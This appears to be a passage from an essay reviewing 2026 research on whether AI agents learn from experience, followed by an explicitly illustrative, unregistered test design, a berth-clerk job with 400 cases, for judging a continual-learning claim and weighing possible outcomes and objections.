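| Claude Opus 5 without memory of earlier rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that let a model write and run programs. The paper emphasises that the best students still reached the highest scores, but this only weakly supports the doubters, because the "best student" is a different person in each game, chosen afterwards from more than 20, while the models' scores are averages of three attempts. Opus 5 scored nearly twice as high as the average student and also improved more.

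The models had one clear advantage, because the students weren't allowed to use code. In the last row, Opus 5 beat the average student's score even without memory, so a high score alone isn't evidence of learning. The rise of 27.1 points is much better evidence.

Some models learned the specific situation more than the rules. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and menus each round but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per round fell from 4.90 points to 2.23, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Notes were sometimes harmful, as when a system that rewrites its own instructions failed once to combine two gems and then instructed itself never to try a whole class of combinations, including some it hadn't tested.

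Results are less favourable on longer, more realistic work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five assignments from 89 professional roles, and later assignments in each series build on earlier ones. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. But a system can fail an assignment because the work is hard, so these figures don't measure learning alone. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps the final task the same and varies the experience before it. It concludes that today's leading agents "are not yet continual learners", although one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, gained 12.57 points on mystery puzzles from solving earlier ones.

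How quickly agents are getting better at learning may matter more than how well they learn now. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and estimates that their learning speed doubles about every three months. It plots each agent's best score so far, which can rise simply because the agent has made more attempts. However, agents that kept going did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, so at least part of the rise came from experience.

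Researchers have also made progress on making lessons last. *Learning by Doing* (2026) turns records of successful work into written instructions, which raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on one set of simulated app tasks from 50.3% to 72.8%. *LatentSkill* (2026) converts written skills into small changes to a model's parameters, which worked better than putting the text in the prompt. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model edited its own parameters and became 6.6 points more accurate on unseen mathematics problems.

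The efficiency half of the claim is therefore already false for short text games, at least if the standard is an average student. The ARC-AGI-3 results, in which GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people, are further evidence against it. There is less evidence against the claim that models don't learn *lastingly*, because Li and colleagues erased everything between attempts and the longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours. A new test should focus on whether a model still knows a job after moving on to other work.

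### The form

**This form is an illustration. Nobody has registered or run this test, and the names, numbers and dates are examples.**

| Part | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The largest model of one family, trained with at most 10^26 operations and on sale by 31 December 2027, will learn an invented clerical job from 400 cases as well as adults do, and will still know it after working at another job. | It names a budget, a skill, a standard and a date, so it can be false. |
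| Job | Berth clerk at an imaginary port. For each ship, the clerk chooses a berth, a fee and whether to inspect. A handbook gives 20 rules, and the clerk must infer 20 more from penalties. Half the hidden rules defy common sense, and some change after case 200. | Experience is the only source for the hidden rules, and the change catches learners who cling to old notes. |
| Rule books | A sealed program draws 30 versions of the rules after the models go on sale. | One lucky or unlucky guess about a rule affects every case under it, so many cases from one version would tell us little. |
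| Practice | 20 hours for people, at three minutes a case. Models get the same 400 cases in the same order. | The test compares learning from equal experience, and models read much faster than people. |
| Interruption | 100 cases of a different invented job, then the final test. People sit it two weeks after their last practice case. | This shows whether new work displaces the old. |
| People | 180 adults who have finished secondary school, six for each rule book. Two sit the final test without practice, two practise and keep their notes, and two practise and hand their notes in. Pay depends on the final score, and people who stop practising early still sit the test. | The unpractised group shows how much people can do from the handbook alone. |
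| Models | Three sizes trained with the same recipe, using 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, none distilled from another. Any developer may also enter one other system. | A hundredfold range can reveal a plateau, and the extra entrants are there for the open-recipe claim. |
| Arms | *No memory*: only the handbook. *Memory*: notes and past cases, with fixed parameters. *Retraining*: parameters updated by methods published before registration, with all notes and records then deleted. *Open*: any other method. | Each reply to the doubters gets its own score. |
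| Tools | A calculator and a searchable notebook for everyone, no programming, and at most $5 of computing per case for a model, apart from retraining. | Programs gave the models an advantage over the students in the text games. |
| Final test | 50 new cases per rule book, 1,500 in all. A case is right if all three decisions are right. | New cases require the rule, since remembering old answers won't help. |
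| Pass mark | The model's average score and its average gain both at least equal those of practised people. If either difference is within two standard errors, the testers add 30 rule books, once, and the new averages decide. | The score shows that the model can do the job, and the gain shows that it learned it. |
| Judges | One person named by each side and a third whom both accept. A program scores the cases, and the judges rule on faulty cases and on which methods are new. | People are most likely to argue about what counts as a new method. |
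| Dates | Registration on 1 March 2027, testing from January to March 2028, appeals until 31 May. The test is void if no family qualifies, or if a model scores over 60% without memory. | Patel described working continual learning as a possibility for the end of 2027, and a job that is easy without practice can't measure learning. |

The developer tries both the memory arm and the retraining arm on a public rehearsal job, then chooses one. The model's performance in that arm determines the result. The test compares a model in the memory arm with the people who kept their notes, and a model in the retraining arm with the people who handed theirs in.

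The second half of the pass mark applies Asawa and colleagues' formula for gain to people as well as models. Suppose unpractised people get 30% of cases right and practised people get 72%. Practice gained them 42 of the 70 points they were missing, a gain of 60%. A model that gets 55% right without memory must reach 82%, because 60% of the 45 points it was missing is 27. If it reached only 75%, it would do the job better than people but fail the test, since it learned less than they did from the same cases.

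The people would work about 3,450 hours, which would cost roughly $86,000 at $25 an hour. The three models would handle 103,500 cases in the first three arms, which would cost at most about $520,000. Training the family would cost far more, so the test is realistic only if a developer already has three suitable models or wants them for another purpose.

### What each outcome would mean

None of the outcomes would count for or against the loss claim. For the fixed-recipe claim, the recipe is whatever the chosen model family used. That probably includes reinforcement learning, so the result wouldn't show what text prediction can do alone. "Flat" means the gain changes by less than 5 points between the smallest and largest models, with sampling error taken into account.

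| Outcome | Fixed-recipe claim | Open-recipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| All three sizes pass | Survives, though this skill needs much less than the full budget | Survives, but growth over this range gets no credit |
| Gain rises with size and the largest passes | Survives, with scale as the likely cause | Supported, including "mainly by growing" |
| Gain rises with size but none passes | False at 10^26 operations, with some reason to try a larger budget | False for this date unless another entrant passes |
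| Flat, and none passes | False at 10^26 operations, and doubtful at larger budgets | False for this date unless another entrant passes, and growth would then need separate evidence |
| Only a new method passes | False at 10^26 operations | Counts against it, because someone had to invent the missing part |

The last row depends on the cutoff for the list of published methods. Patel treats retraining from work sessions as part of a coming paradigm, while a believer would call it ordinary engineering. Under the form, any method published before registration counts as ordinary engineering. A doubter who thinks this is too generous to the believer has to object before signing.

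### What the loser would say

If the model failed, someone who believes the claim would probably say that the testers had used it badly. The rehearsal job is meant to prevent this objection. The developer uses it to tune the harness, and also chooses the deciding arm and approves the final settings. Saying that the model was too small wouldn't be a valid defense either, because the statement specifies the budget.

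A model could pass because its developer had trained it on thousands of invented clerical jobs. Drawing the rules after release prevents memorisation, and comparison with the no-memory arm accounts for what the model could already do, but neither rules out earlier practice at learning jobs of this kind. The form would have to require developers to declare such training, though a dishonest declaration could go undetected. The judges would exclude a model whose training environments imitated the rehearsal job. General practice at picking up new work would be acceptable, since adults have had plenty of it.

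The doubter's best objection is that 400 cases are too few. At 2,000 tokens each, they total 800,000 tokens, which can fit in a large context window, so a pass in the memory arm wouldn't show that a model could learn from years of work. Deleting the record in the retraining arm partly answers this objection, and both sides should agree beforehand that a pass in the memory arm counts only for jobs of about this length. A follow-up with 4,000 cases would be harder to pass by keeping every case in the context window, because the 8 million tokens would take up about 2.6 terabytes at Llama 3's rate and the $5 limit would still apply.
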